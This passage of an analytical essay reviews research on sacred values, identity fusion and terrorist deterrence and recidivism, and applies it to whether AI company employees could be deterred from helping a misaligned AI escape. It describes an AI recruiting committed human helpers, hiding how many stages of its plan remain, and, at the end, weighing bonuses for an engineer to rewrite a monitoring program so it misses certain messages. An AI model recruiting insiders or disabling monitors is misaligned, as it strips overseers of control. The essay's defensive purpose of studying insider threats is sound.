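*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) looked for this effect among people with a direct stake in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issue in question. The researchers classed the issue as sacred to anyone who ruled out trading it, however great the benefit to their own people.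 By this test, 46% of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54% of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and about 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

Each participant then read one of three hypothetical peace deals, assigned at random. The basic deal demanded a painful concession in exchange for peace. In one experiment, settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second deal added a material benefit, here $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead added a symbolic benefit, with the Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return. This changed nothing in practice, because the basic deal already said Israel would take in no refugees.

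People who opposed compromise but didn't hold the issue sacred behaved as the formula predicts. The added benefit made them less angry and reduced their support for violent opposition to the deal. The same benefit made people who held the issue sacred angrier and increased their support for violent opposition. Some versions offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash and produced the same pattern, so distaste for money cannot be the whole explanation. Ginges and colleagues think the offer itself causes the outrage, by treating a moral commitment as something that can be traded.

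More than half of the settlers did not hold the land sacred by this test, even though they lived on it and opposed giving it up. A strong conviction is therefore not always sacred, and people without a sacred value responded to incentives in the ordinary way. Some committed helpers might likewise refuse any sum, while others whose opinions sound just as firm might accept a large enough one.

The settlers and students were reacting to offers, whereas deterrence by punishment relies on threats. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, tested both in online experiments with 1,997 Iranians. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would each give up their nuclear energy programmes. Another version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added the threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. Of the 1,418 people who read about nuclear energy,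 14% said that Iran should not stop the programme however great the benefits. Adding either money or a threat made this group approve of the deal less and expect more anger from other Iranians. Neither addition changed the responses of the other participants.

People might reject a generous offer for calculating reasons, because it looks like a trick. Dehghani and colleagues asked participants how misleading they found each deal, and controlling for their answers did not change the result. A problem that is harder to dismiss is that the researchers combined money and threats before testing for backfire, because they had found no difference between the effects of the two. The result is therefore weaker evidence about threats alone than about incentives in general.

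The effect did not appear in a companion experiment about nuclear weapons. Of the 579 people in it, 13% held the programme sacred, but money and threats did not make them more hostile. With only 75 such people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and a direct comparison with the energy experiment found no reliable difference in the size of the backfire. But the result leaves open whether refusing to trade is enough to make people react badly to an offer.

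The Iranian studies are useful for thinking about AI because nuclear energy and the dispute over it were new, whereas Jerusalem has a long history. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), which reported an earlier and smaller experiment, also found that offers of money increased disapproval of a deal among some Iranians. The freedom of AI systems could in principle become sacred to some people within a few years, although this is an inference from a national cause that a government had promoted heavily.

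If threats do backfire, the formula can account for this only if the value of duty depends on the threat. Suppose the company doubles the cost of punishment from $1 million to $2 million. At a 30% chance of punishment, this adds $300,000 to the expected cost of helping. If the company's harshness also makes defying it worth $400,000 more to the helper, the new penalty makes them more likely to help.

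All these participants were reacting to hypothetical deals between governments, and for some questions they predicted how other people would feel. A committed helper would be deciding whether to risk their own freedom. Someone may be furious at the suggestion that their country should give in to sanctions and still be afraid of prison. Records of how offenders responded to actual penalties are better evidence on that point.

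### Real money and brain scans

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) studied personal values instead of national ones, and used real money. The 43 participants chose between 62 pairs of opposing statements, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and its Coke equivalent to statements about God and about killing an innocent person. For each answer, they could then name a price between $1 and $100 to sell it, or refuse to sell. Two dice determined whether each sale went through, and at the end participants signed a document that listed the opposite of every answer they had sold.

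On average, people were willing to sell 59% of their answers. The researchers treated an answer that someone refused to sell as sacred to that person. When participants answered the questions again 6 to 14 months later, 96% of these sacred choices were unchanged, and participants said they had based 73% of them on right and wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

The researchers had also scanned 32 of the participants while they read the statements, before they knew about the sale. Statements that a person later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to moral judgement and the retrieval of rules. Parts of the parietal cortex associated with costs and benefits were more active when people read statements they were willing to sell. Berns and colleagues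 concluded that people treat sacred values as rules, without estimating what the outcomes are worth.

The sums were tiny, however. A participant's payment was the average over all the answers, so selling one more answer would typically have added about 80 cents. Refusing to sign away a belief in God for 80 cents does not show that a person would refuse $200,000. The researchers argue that a higher limit would have made little difference because few people named prices near $100, but people who would have sold for $10,000 had no way to say so.

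The study also gives a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say that no sum would move them. Before the sale, the researchers asked whether people would accept money to change the corresponding belief or behaviour in real life. People sold their answers more often than they had said they would accept such money. The comparison is imperfect, because signing a piece of paper doesn't commit anyone to anything.

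*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports brain scans of people with much more extreme commitments, supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group associated with al-Qaeda. A brain area involved in deliberate control was less active when they decided how far they would go for a sacred value, including whether they would fight and die for it, than when the value was not sacred. This fits the idea that they were weighing the downsides less. But brain activity is indirect evidence of how somebody is reasoning, and the participants were not facing an actual fight. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, also notes that the most direct studies of this kind used people selected for their extreme views, which limits what the results can show about others. The findings may therefore not apply to an engineer who sympathises with an AI.

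### Devoted actors and identity fusion

A sacred value may not be enough to make somebody act. According to *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025), the people most willing to make sacrifices are devoted actors, who hold sacred values and have also fused with a group that shares them. Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with the group. Researchers often measure it with pictures of a small circle marked "Me" and a large one for the group, and count people as fused if they choose the picture in which the small circle is completely inside the large one.

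Atran's research group tested these ideas in northern Iraq in early 2016 by interviewing 56 fighters who had faced Islamic State in a battle for the village of Kudilah. They were Kurdish Peshmerga, Kurdish soldiers in the Iraqi army and members of a Sunni Arab militia. Each fighter said which of five things they would do for a sacred value such as an independent Kurdistan: die, let their family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The researchers also made them choose between their values and their groups, such as their family. The 59% who put at least one value above their own family were willing to make more of the sacrifices than the others. In an online study of 545 people in Spain, more than three-quarters chose the group over the value, and for most of them the group was their family.

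These fighters had already risked their lives, which makes their answers more credible than those of people who fill in a questionnaire at home. About half had been wounded, and they were willing to make more sacrifices than the others. Their commitment may have led them to take the risks that got them wounded, but being wounded may also have deepened it. All 56 counted as devoted actors, so the interviews could not show whether devoted actors fight harder than other soldiers.

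The same research bears on whether devoted people care about their chance of success. The fighters rated each side's physical strength, meaning its troops and weapons, and its spiritual strength, meaning conviction and courage. Their willingness to make sacrifices rose with their side's advantage in spiritual strength, but had no reliable link to its advantage in physical strength. Atran takes results like these as evidence that devoted actors do not weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. But fighters may think that the side with more conviction usually wins, and so count spiritual strength when they estimate their chance of success. Participants in the wider research did rate spiritual strength as more important than physical strength in winning a battle.

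Separate evidence from Israel fits Atran's view better. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice than with what the violence would achieve. If committed helpers thought this way, making an AI's plan less likely to succeed would deter them less than it would deter the simple believer in the formula. That study also measured opinions, and its participants were living through a long conflict.

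Devoted actors can be common. Atran reports that they made up about a third of residents in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of militant recruitment, and about a fifth of people in Gaza in early 2025. In a survey of 613 people likely to respond to an invasion of Taiwan, such as reservists and first responders, the figure was 49%. Most of them have presumably never done anything extreme, so the label alone is a poor guide to who will act. In Spain, only 12% qualified as devoted actors for democracy, and they were more willing than others to make sacrifices only after researchers reminded them of terrorism. A threat to the cause may matter as much as belief in it. By analogy, a plan to delete an AI system might turn some quiet sympathisers into helpers.

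The evidence for the theory is weaker outside war. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies on gun control and abortion with 1,272 participants in the United States and Spain. The researchers measured participants' identity fusion with their position, how sacred they considered it, and their moral conviction about it, and asked how willing they were to fight or die for it. Fusion was the strongest predictor in every study. Sacredness improved the prediction beyond the other two measures in only one. The researchers also found no sign that fusion and sacredness strengthened each other's effects, although that is a central claim of the devoted actor theory. Together, the three measures explained between 12% and 28% of the variation in participants' willingness to fight or die.

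Martel and colleagues suggest that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups, or that their questions about fusion were better than their other questions. Their participants were ordinary members of the public, who may resemble an AI company's staff more than fighters in Iraq do. If their results carry over, an employee's refusal to bargain would be a weaker warning sign than the feeling that an AI system's cause is part of who they are.

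Fusion can occur outside ethnic groups and war. In *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*, more than 70% of campaigners at demonstrations had fused with their group, and they expressed more willingness than others to fight or die for it. People can also fuse with a group they do not belong to, according to *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles*, and with values or abstractions such as democracy, according to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*. So a person could conceivably fuse with an AI system or with the cause of freeing AI systems. The last paper describes the sense of responsibility that fusion brings as almost irreversible, although its title indicates that fusion based on shared suffering can fade.

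Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they would do, but there are exceptions. Martel and colleagues cite research from the 2011 Libyan civil war in which fusion with a battalion was associated with volunteering for the front line instead of support work. In 35 Spanish prisons, Atran and others found that convicted jihadists stayed fused with their group and values over an average of 56 months, while members of violent gangs became less fused with theirs. Imprisonment did not end the jihadists' attachment, but the prospect of it might still have deterred them beforehand.

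Independent replication would help a good deal, because Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges both worked on the Israeli–Palestinian experiments, both Iranian studies and the study in which people sold their answers. They have found similar patterns in several countries, but a team without a stake in the theory might make different choices about design and analysis. Large replication projects in the social sciences have reproduced only about half of the findings they tested. The evidence for the backfire effect in Iran came from fewer than 200 people, and the effect on approval of the deal only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

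### Concessions that cost no money

People who refuse to trade a sacred value for money may still compromise for other reasons. In experiments by Ginges and colleagues, those who held an issue sacred were less hostile to a deal when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. In one version, Israel would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them. Symbolic concessions roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust. They also halved the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack, and cut intense support for violence among settlers to about a quarter. The effect on settlers' average support for violence was less certain.

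Ginges and colleagues suggest that the concessions worked because people want losses to be fair. A compromise feels less like a surrender when the adversary has also given up something it holds sacred. They quote a Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, who said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for "our tragedy in 1948", and that talks about the right of return could follow. The concessions probably did not work by making peace look more practical, since participants did not become more confident that the deal would succeed. Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who also interviewed leaders for *Reframing Sacred Values*, argue that changing how each side frames its values can help resolve such disputes.

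Committed people can also be deterred by harm to something else they value. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that the prospect of continued conflict endangering Israeli democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. People weigh sacred values against each other and do not treat them as infinitely valuable. A helper who would not be deterred by the threat of prison might therefore stop on learning that the AI's plan would get a colleague killed, or that a botched escape would lead the company to delete the system they were trying to free.

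A symbolic concession to a committed helper is harder to define. A company might admit that it had treated an AI system carelessly, or promise to preserve the system instead of deleting it. If the helper's main demand was that the company take the system's interests seriously, either step could remove part of the reason for helping. But the experiments involved two peoples who each knew what the other held sacred. A helper may not believe that an AI company holds anything sacred, and would then have little reason to see its admission as a sacrifice.

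## How punishment has worked on committed offenders

Governments have punished terrorists for decades, so there are records of how committed people responded to real penalties, but these records are easy to misread.

After the attacks of September 2001, many American officials and scholars thought deterrence could do little against terrorism. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2005), the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva dispute three arguments for this view: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their goals above anything a government could threaten, and that a government cannot retaliate against people it cannot find.

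### Three arguments against deterrence

Deterrence can work on people who are not perfectly rational, as long as what they stand to gain or lose has enough influence on what they do. Trager and Zagorcheva think this is usually true of terrorist groups, which rank their goals, choose tactics that have worked before, and cooperate with organisations whose beliefs they reject. In their view, even suicide attacks spread because they had proved effective at forcing concessions from democracies.

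This reply is about groups, where a leader who weighs the consequences can send out a follower who barely considers them. It is less reassuring about a believer who acts alone. If an AI system recruited the believer, the AI might weigh the consequences, and a company could then discourage it by making the plan less likely to work, whatever the believer thought about prison. That is an inference, and it assumes that the AI weighs the downsides of a plan in a way its developers can predict.

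Finding terrorists is partly a matter of effort. Many groups have known bases, and states have tracked down members of more scattered groups when they made it a priority. A state that cannot find a group's members can still set back their cause, for example by giving aid to the government they are fighting. An AI company can find its own employees more easily, since it knows where they live and pays their salaries, but it has difficulty noticing when one of them has done something wrong. Finding offenders is a bigger problem when they are anonymous supporters outside the company, or an AI that has copied itself to unknown computers.

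Trager and Zagorcheva consider motivation the most serious difficulty in deterring people. They define it as how much people value their political goals over other things, such as life, liberty, property and social standing. They accept that the threat of prison or death may not stop someone who is motivated enough. But such a person has a lot to lose if the cause suffers, so a state can threaten the cause instead.

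Trager and Zagorcheva's example is the fighting in the 1990s between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A large Israeli operation in 1996 failed to make Hezbollah give up its aims or stop attacking Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. But that year Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. In 2005, Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. They think Hezbollah accepted this limit because breaking it could have left the group unable to fight at all.

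A threat of this kind works only if the group believes that the state will hold back if the group complies, and if there is some outcome that both sides prefer to all-out conflict. Where their aims are exactly opposed, no such outcome exists and deterrence is impossible. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that, for the United States, this was true only of parts of al-Qaida. They also warned that a group may seem deterred when it is only building strength for a larger attack.

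Similarly, a committed helper might hold back for fear that a failed escape would get the AI deleted, but that fear would not stop a helper who expected the company to delete the AI anyway.

### Supporters and early stages

It is probably too late to deter a suicide bomber moments before the explosion, but a large attack also depends on people who supply money, housing, documents and transport. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that some of these people are less committed than the attackers and have more to lose. Financiers, for instance, own assets that a government can find and seize. Even if a state cannot deter a group's core members, it may still deter the people and allied organisations they rely on.

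Committed offenders can also be easier to deter early in a plot. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg for the September 2001 attacks as early as 1996, and over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas, accommodation and flying lessons. At the start of such a plot, nobody knows whether it will succeed. Even people who would die for a plot that was certain to succeed may be unwilling to begin one that will probably fail, so a milder or less likely punishment can be enough to stop them.

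The believer from the earlier calculations shows how large this effect could be. This person values the AI's freedom at $2 million and faces an expected punishment of $300,000. Suppose the AI's plan needs the believer's help and has five stages, each with a 60% chance of success. Before the first stage, the plan has about an 8% chance of working, so the believer refuses because the expected gain of about $156,000 is less than the expected punishment. Before the last stage, the chance is 60% and the expected gain is $1.2 million, so the believer helps even though the expected punishment is the same.

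The calculation does not work for everyone. A believer who values doing their duty at $500,000 would help even at the first stage, because that value alone outweighs the threat. An AI could also hide how many stages remained, or ask for help only with the last one.

Deterring one supporter does a group little harm if another can take over, and Trager and Zagorcheva note that terrorist networks can often replace people. An AI that needed someone with access to a particular monitoring system might have only a few candidates, depending on how the company controls access. Each refusal would then set the AI back more than it would a terrorist group.

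The argument about supporters is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reasoning. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that the United States shut down several sources of terrorist money after 2001. This shows that a determined government can find financiers, but not how many other people chose not to give money because they feared punishment.

### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Abu Sayyaf

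Their main test compares two armed groups in the southern Philippines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) wanted greater autonomy for the region's Muslims. It fought on after the Philippine army overran its main base in 2000, which suggests it was highly motivated. It had let foreign militants train in its camps and had worked with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in Southeast Asia.

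After September 2001, the United States threatened to add the MILF to its list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The US ambassador also warned that the MILF's area would lose $30 million in American aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. The United States had little stake in the local conflict, so it could offer to stay out. In November 2002, the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave intelligence to the Philippine military for operations against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that seems to have mainly wanted ransom money.

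Between January and July 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation against Abu Sayyaf itself that killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings. The troops had hoped to free three hostages, but two of them died.

Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that a threat combined with an offer achieved more than force did. But the groups were very different. The MILF was much larger and, unlike a kidnapping gang, had political aims that the Philippine government could partly meet. In 2003 American officials were still telling the MILF to cut its ties, so its promise the year before had evidently not settled the matter. Peace talks had also begun well before September 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about how much the threats helped those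 talks.

Even if the threats worked, the MILF gave up an alliance and not its cause, which is probably the most useful part of the case for thinking about committed helpers. Someone who believes that an AI system deserves freedom may refuse to give up that belief under any threat, but may still refrain from switching off a monitoring program. If a company punished the belief as well, it would have nothing left to offer in return for restraint.

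### When punishment was followed by more attacks

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) tested six of the main measures the British government took against that violence from 1969 to 1992. It used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to see whether new attacks became more or less likely after each measure.

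The test compared the theory that crackdowns reduce attacks by deterring terrorists with the theory that they can increase attacks by making the government seem less legitimate. *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, a University of Maryland thesis, tested the same theories on six government interventions, using data on 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups.

Three of the six measures seem to have increased the risk of attacks and two had no apparent effect, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, was followed by a significant fall in that risk. LaFree and colleagues therefore found more support for backlash than for deterrence.

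Governments tend to crack down when violence is already getting worse, so worsening violence may explain both a harsh measure and a rise in attacks. A model can only partly allow for this. Six measures in one conflict are also too few to show which features of a crackdown provoke people. Operation Motorman may not show that punishment works either, since deploying so many soldiers would have made attacks harder to carry out as well as making arrest more likely.

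Better evidence on the type of punishment comes from Israel, whose army demolished Palestinian homes for two reasons during the uprising that began in 2000. Punitive demolitions destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and of others whom Israel suspected or had convicted of involvement in violence. Precautionary demolitions destroyed houses in places that gunmen could use, regardless of who lived there.

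Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, matched the place and date of these demolitions with the home districts of all Palestinian suicide attackers between 2000 and 2005. They compared changes within each district over time and controlled for curfews, Palestinian deaths in Israeli operations, and events that affected every district at once.

A typical-sized increase in punitive demolitions (one standard deviation) led to 11.7% fewer suicide attackers from an average district in the following month. A one-standard-deviation increase in precautionary demolitions led to 48.7% more. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that punishment deters when it is selective and backfires when it is indiscriminate. People who will lose their homes whatever they do have no reason to hold back, and the loss gives them more cause for anger.

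A standard deviation represents a different number of houses for each kind of demolition, so the two percentages do not show that one kind had four times the effect of the other. The data on precautionary demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, and most of these demolitions took place in Gaza. The army could also have been carrying out other operations alongside the punitive demolitions. The researchers checked for this using delays in the approval process that were unrelated to the level of violence, and the result held.

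The finding about punitive demolitions is surprising because the attackers expected to die before any court could punish them. Some of them apparently still cared about what would happen to their families. Israeli officials also describe cases in which relatives contacted the army to stop an attack and save their home. Believers may therefore discount harm to themselves much more than harm to people they love.

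This does not justify punishing a helper's relatives. Human rights organisations have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the demolitions are a war crime because they punish innocent people for what others did. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying state from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israel says this exception applies, and the court has repeatedly declined to interfere. Benmelech and colleagues add that demolitions might increase other kinds of attack, which their study did not measure.

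Udi Shani, an Israeli general who led a committee on the demolition policy, told The New Republic that most of the professionals the committee heard from wanted the demolitions to continue. The committee still opposed the policy, partly for moral reasons and partly because of how it looked to the public.

Ordinary punishment can also affect a family without targeting it. An engineer with young children might fear prison mainly because of what it would do to the children. David Greenglass, the machinist who spied at Los Alamos, seems to have feared it for this reason after the FBI confronted him. A committed helper with close family ties may therefore be easier to deter than the strength of their beliefs suggests.

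The contrast between selective and indiscriminate punishment probably matters for AI companies too. If a company investigated or dismissed every employee who had argued for the interests of AI systems, it would punish people who had broken no rule along with those who had. Some of the innocent might then conclude that they had little more to lose by helping an AI. This inference extends from a military occupation to a workplace, where the penalties and grievances would be much smaller.

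### What terrorists do after prison

The strongest evidence that committed people respond to punishment appears to come from released terrorists. In most countries, their recorded rates of return to terrorism are low, often far lower than the reoffending rates of ordinary criminals. If believers cared little about prison, many of them should return.

*Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026), the most recent large study, followed 407 people whom Belgian courts had convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. By November 2024, 76 of them (18.7%) had been convicted of a later offence, but only ten (2.5%) had been convicted of another terrorism offence. For just over half of the 76, the first later offence was a traffic offence.

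American terrorists have reoffended even less. Hodwitz (2021), in *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)*, identified 354 people who had left prison or otherwise returned to the community after a terrorism-related conviction. Eleven of them (3.1%) had reoffended by mid-2020. An earlier round of the study found that four out of 247 (1.6%) had. The new offences included minor theft, misuse of food stamps and driving without a licence. The only one with a possible link to terrorism was committed by a people smuggler whose earlier customers had included members of Hezbollah. By comparison, US Justice Department research found that police rearrested 68% of released state prisoners within three years.

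*Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (Silke and Morrison, 2020) collects figures from several other countries. Some of these figures appear in the table with the Belgian and American results.

| People followed | Any recorded reoffending | Terrorism-related reoffending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium: 407 convicted, 2006–2024 | 18.7% | 2.5% | Vande Velde and Mine |
| United States: 354 released, 2001–2020 | 3.1% | None confirmed | Hodwitz |
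| England and Wales: 196 released, 2013–2019 | Not reported | 3% | Silke and Morrison |
| Netherlands: 189 under supervision, 2012–2018 | 5.8% | 4.2% | Silke and Morrison |
| Northern Ireland: 453 released in 1998, followed to 2011 | 5% | 2.2% | Silke and Morrison |

The figures do not all measure the same thing. The Northern Irish figures count people sent back to prison, some because of allegations. The English and Welsh figure counts only new convictions, so it leaves out Usman Khan, who killed two people in London in 2019 before police shot him dead. Including him raises the rate to 3.6%. An earlier Belgian study of 557 jihadist prisoners, which Silke and Morrison also describe, found that 2.3% had reoffended, or 4.8% including those suspected of returning to terrorist activity.

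Comparing terrorists' rate of new terrorism convictions with ordinary offenders' rate of new convictions of any kind would be misleading. But the Dutch and American terrorists also had low rates when all offences were counted. In the Netherlands, the rate was 5.8%, compared with 45% to 56% for other people under the probation service's supervision.

Israel is the main exception. Hasisi, Carmel and colleagues (2019), in *Crime and Terror*, found that 60.2% of terrorism offenders from Jerusalem reoffended within five years, compared with 41.3% of ordinary criminals. Silke and Morrison doubt that these prisoners are comparable with convicted terrorists elsewhere. The prisoners had served an average of 32 weeks, some less than a week, and some had no conviction, so many of them could have been rioters or protesters.

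But the Israeli result may also reflect a real difference. The conflict there was still going on, and people who belonged to a terrorist organisation were more likely to reoffend. In Northern Ireland, the prisoners came out under a peace agreement, so those who stopped fighting may have done so because the conflict had ended, not because prison deterred them.

### Why the rates are low

Close supervision probably explains part of the difference. In Britain, released terrorists may have to wear an electronic tag, keep a curfew and limit whom they meet and how they use the internet. In the United States, courts sentenced 78% of the terrorism offenders in Hodwitz's study to supervised release. Such supervision makes new crimes harder to commit and easier to detect. One person in the study came back to the authorities' attention for using a computer in breach of parole. Hodwitz therefore thinks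 it unlikely that many offenders were hiding their crimes better.

Supervision cannot fully explain why so few terrorists reoffend. Serious sex offenders in England and Wales are supervised under the same system, and 13% of them reoffended within a year, compared with 3% of terrorists over a longer period. Supervision also does not always prevent attacks. Sudesh Amman stabbed two people in London in 2020, ten days after leaving prison, while police were watching him closely.

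Age may matter too, since people generally commit fewer crimes as they get older. The Americans in Hodwitz's study were 33 on average when convicted, and their average prison sentence was 12.5 years, so many will be well into middle age when they get out. In Israel, people who were older at release reoffended less, but in Belgium, age seemed to make no difference among people whose first recorded crime was terrorism.

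The groups also differ before anyone goes to prison. Ordinary prisoners include many people who steal regularly or have long criminal records. Silke and Morrison argue that terrorists commit crimes for a political purpose, are less likely to return to crime in general, and tend to be more psychologically stable than other violent offenders. In Belgium, people with more than ten earlier convictions had about 20 times the reoffending risk of people with none. A low reoffending rate among terrorists may therefore result as much from their previous lives as from punishment.

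The same problem limits what the figures show about paid helpers. People who offend for money often reoffend, but this is weak evidence that paid helpers would be harder to deter than believers, because an engineer who takes a bribe from an AI would have little in common with a habitual thief. It would be more useful to compare believers with bribe-takers who had similar jobs and no criminal record.

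Many studies also end too soon. Someone who left an English prison in December 2019 had almost no time to reoffend before the count stopped. In Belgium, Vande Velde and Mine found no new convictions among the 80 people sentenced in 2022 or later, and attribute this largely to court and record-keeping delays. An earlier round of their research had put overall reoffending at 9.9%, about half the later figure. The figure rose partly because the later round had four more years of data and partly because it left out people convicted in their absence, whose later lives are hard to trace.

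The researchers also counted time without reoffending from conviction rather than release, so some of the 407 people were in prison for much of that time. Group leaders had about a quarter of the risk of reoffending of people who had only provided material help. The researchers think this is probably because leaders received longer sentences and so had the opportunity to reoffend later.

The American data may still be missing some minor crimes. Hodwitz relied heavily on court records and news reports, and learned of one old grocery theft only when a local authority began putting its cases online. The study also left out people the United States had deported, who might have offended again elsewhere.

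Even so, it is unlikely that most released terrorists secretly return to violence, because the finding of low reoffending is so consistent across Western countries. But the few who do return can be unusually dangerous. *Doing it again* (Hacker and Pisoiu, 2024) examined jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022 and found that reoffenders' attacks caused significantly more casualties. Reoffenders also worked with other experienced terrorists more often, and they seem to have evaded the authorities more often.

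### Three effects of punishment

Arguments about whether prison deters terrorists often mix up three questions: whether the threat of prison stops people from committing a first offence, whether being punished stops them from committing another, and whether prison prevents crimes by keeping people locked up.

Reoffending rates don't show how well the threat of prison deters first offences. Suppose that 100 people commit terrorist offences and three of them do so again after prison. The reoffending rate would be 3% whether the threat had stopped 900 other people from offending or nobody, because the rate covers only people whom the threat failed to stop the first time.

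Researchers cannot easily tell people who were stopped by a threat from people who never wanted to offend, so it is hard to count how many a threat stops. Trager and Zagorcheva chose to study the Moro Islamic Liberation Front partly for this reason. The group had worked with al-Qaida before, which was evidence that it would have been willing to do so again.

Comparisons between countries provide limited evidence of deterrence. *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (2023) is a study of 28 European Union countries, and its finding matches Nagin's conclusion about ordinary crime. But arrests also stop active terrorists from carrying out attacks, so attacks could fall after more arrests even if nobody else was deterred.

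People may avoid a second offence for reasons other than fear. Some lose interest, quarrel with their group or want a family life. Researchers use the term disengagement for when people stop taking part in a cause, whether or not they still believe in it. The convicted jihadists in Spanish prisons stayed fused with their group and their values. Low reoffending elsewhere suggests that people can keep such beliefs without acting on them again, but nobody has followed the same prisoners closely enough to be sure.

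Imprisonment restrains even someone who cannot be frightened or persuaded, but only while it lasts. An AI company could get some of the same benefit by dismissing an engineer and cancelling their access. However committed the engineer remained, they could no longer switch off the company's monitoring of the AI. They could still send the AI money, advise other helpers or find a job at another company.

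For an insider, the first offence matters most, because a single act might be enough to let an AI escape and the company would probably not give that person a second chance. The best-documented finding about committed offenders is that few of them return to terrorism, but reoffending is the problem that would matter least in this case.

### The helper at the edge of a movement

A committed helper may be less like a suicide attacker, the usual image of a person whom nothing can deter, than like someone who gives a militant money or lends him a flat. An engineer who leaves a monitoring program off for one night expects to live with the consequences, and has a salary, a career and probably friends who would be shocked to hear about it. If the engineer's sympathy for the AI is recent and they have made no sacrifices for it, the risk of losing all this could well be enough to stop them, unless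 they expect the AI to take control before a court can punish them.

However, people who play a small part in a movement can still be strongly committed to it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed on documents, was more devoted to his cause than many people who fought for it. The Belgian figures don't support the idea that supporters are easier to deter, since people who had provided material help reoffended more than leaders did. Differences in sentencing probably explain this, and many of the new offences were minor, but the result is still a reason not to judge people's motivation by their role.

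An insider at an AI company could also have as much to lose as a terrorist group's supporters, yet be as important to an AI's plan as an attacker is to the group's. A terrorist group can usually manage without any one donor, but an AI's plan might depend on one engineer's password. Such an insider could be quite easy to deter, but very dangerous if the company failed to deter them.

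## Whether conviction makes a helper reliable

An AI whose plan depended on one engineer's password would need the engineer to use it at the right moment, work carefully and not tell the company. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the AI) relies on an agent (the engineer) whose effort and loyalty it cannot fully observe. Someone who hires a builder has a mild version of the problem. They can see that a wall is standing but not how well the builder laid the foundations, and they can sue if it falls down. A misaligned AI could not take a helper to court, and might not learn that the helper had let it down until the plan failed.

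### What a believer costs

The economists Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out how organisations such as schools and charities should pay people who care about the organisation's purpose. In their model, an agent works on a project that either succeeds or fails. The agent chooses how much effort, *x*, to put in. Effort equals the probability of success and costs the agent *x*²/2, so each further increase costs more than the last. The principal cannot see the effort but can promise a bonus, *b*, for success. Success also gives the agent satisfaction worth *m*, which is zero for someone who only wants money. The agent's expected gain is *x*(*b* + *m*) − *x*²/2, which is greatest when

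*x* = *b* + *m*

A bonus and a belief in the mission have exactly the same effect on effort, but the belief costs the principal nothing. If success is worth *A* to the principal and the agent has no good offer elsewhere, the most profitable bonus is

*b* = (*A* − *m*) / 2

or nothing at all if the agent cares about success at least as much as the principal does.

Besley and Ghatak's model fits this case quite well, though they were not writing about AI. Suppose an AI wants an engineer to rewrite part of a monitoring program so that it misses certain messages. Success is worth 40 units to the AI, and the units are scaled so that a combined incentive of 40 gives a 40% chance of success.

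| Helper | Value of success to the helper | Best bonus for the AI to offer | Chance of success | Chance of success if the AI cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | 0 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Sympathises, but also wants money | 20 | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Believes strongly | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A helper who strongly wants the AI to succeed works hardest and doesn't need to be paid. This matters most to an AI that has no money or whose promises nobody trusts. A paid helper who does the work first has to trust that the AI will still be running and will pay, while one who is paid first can keep the money and do nothing. Neither problem arises with a helper who works for the AI's success instead of money.

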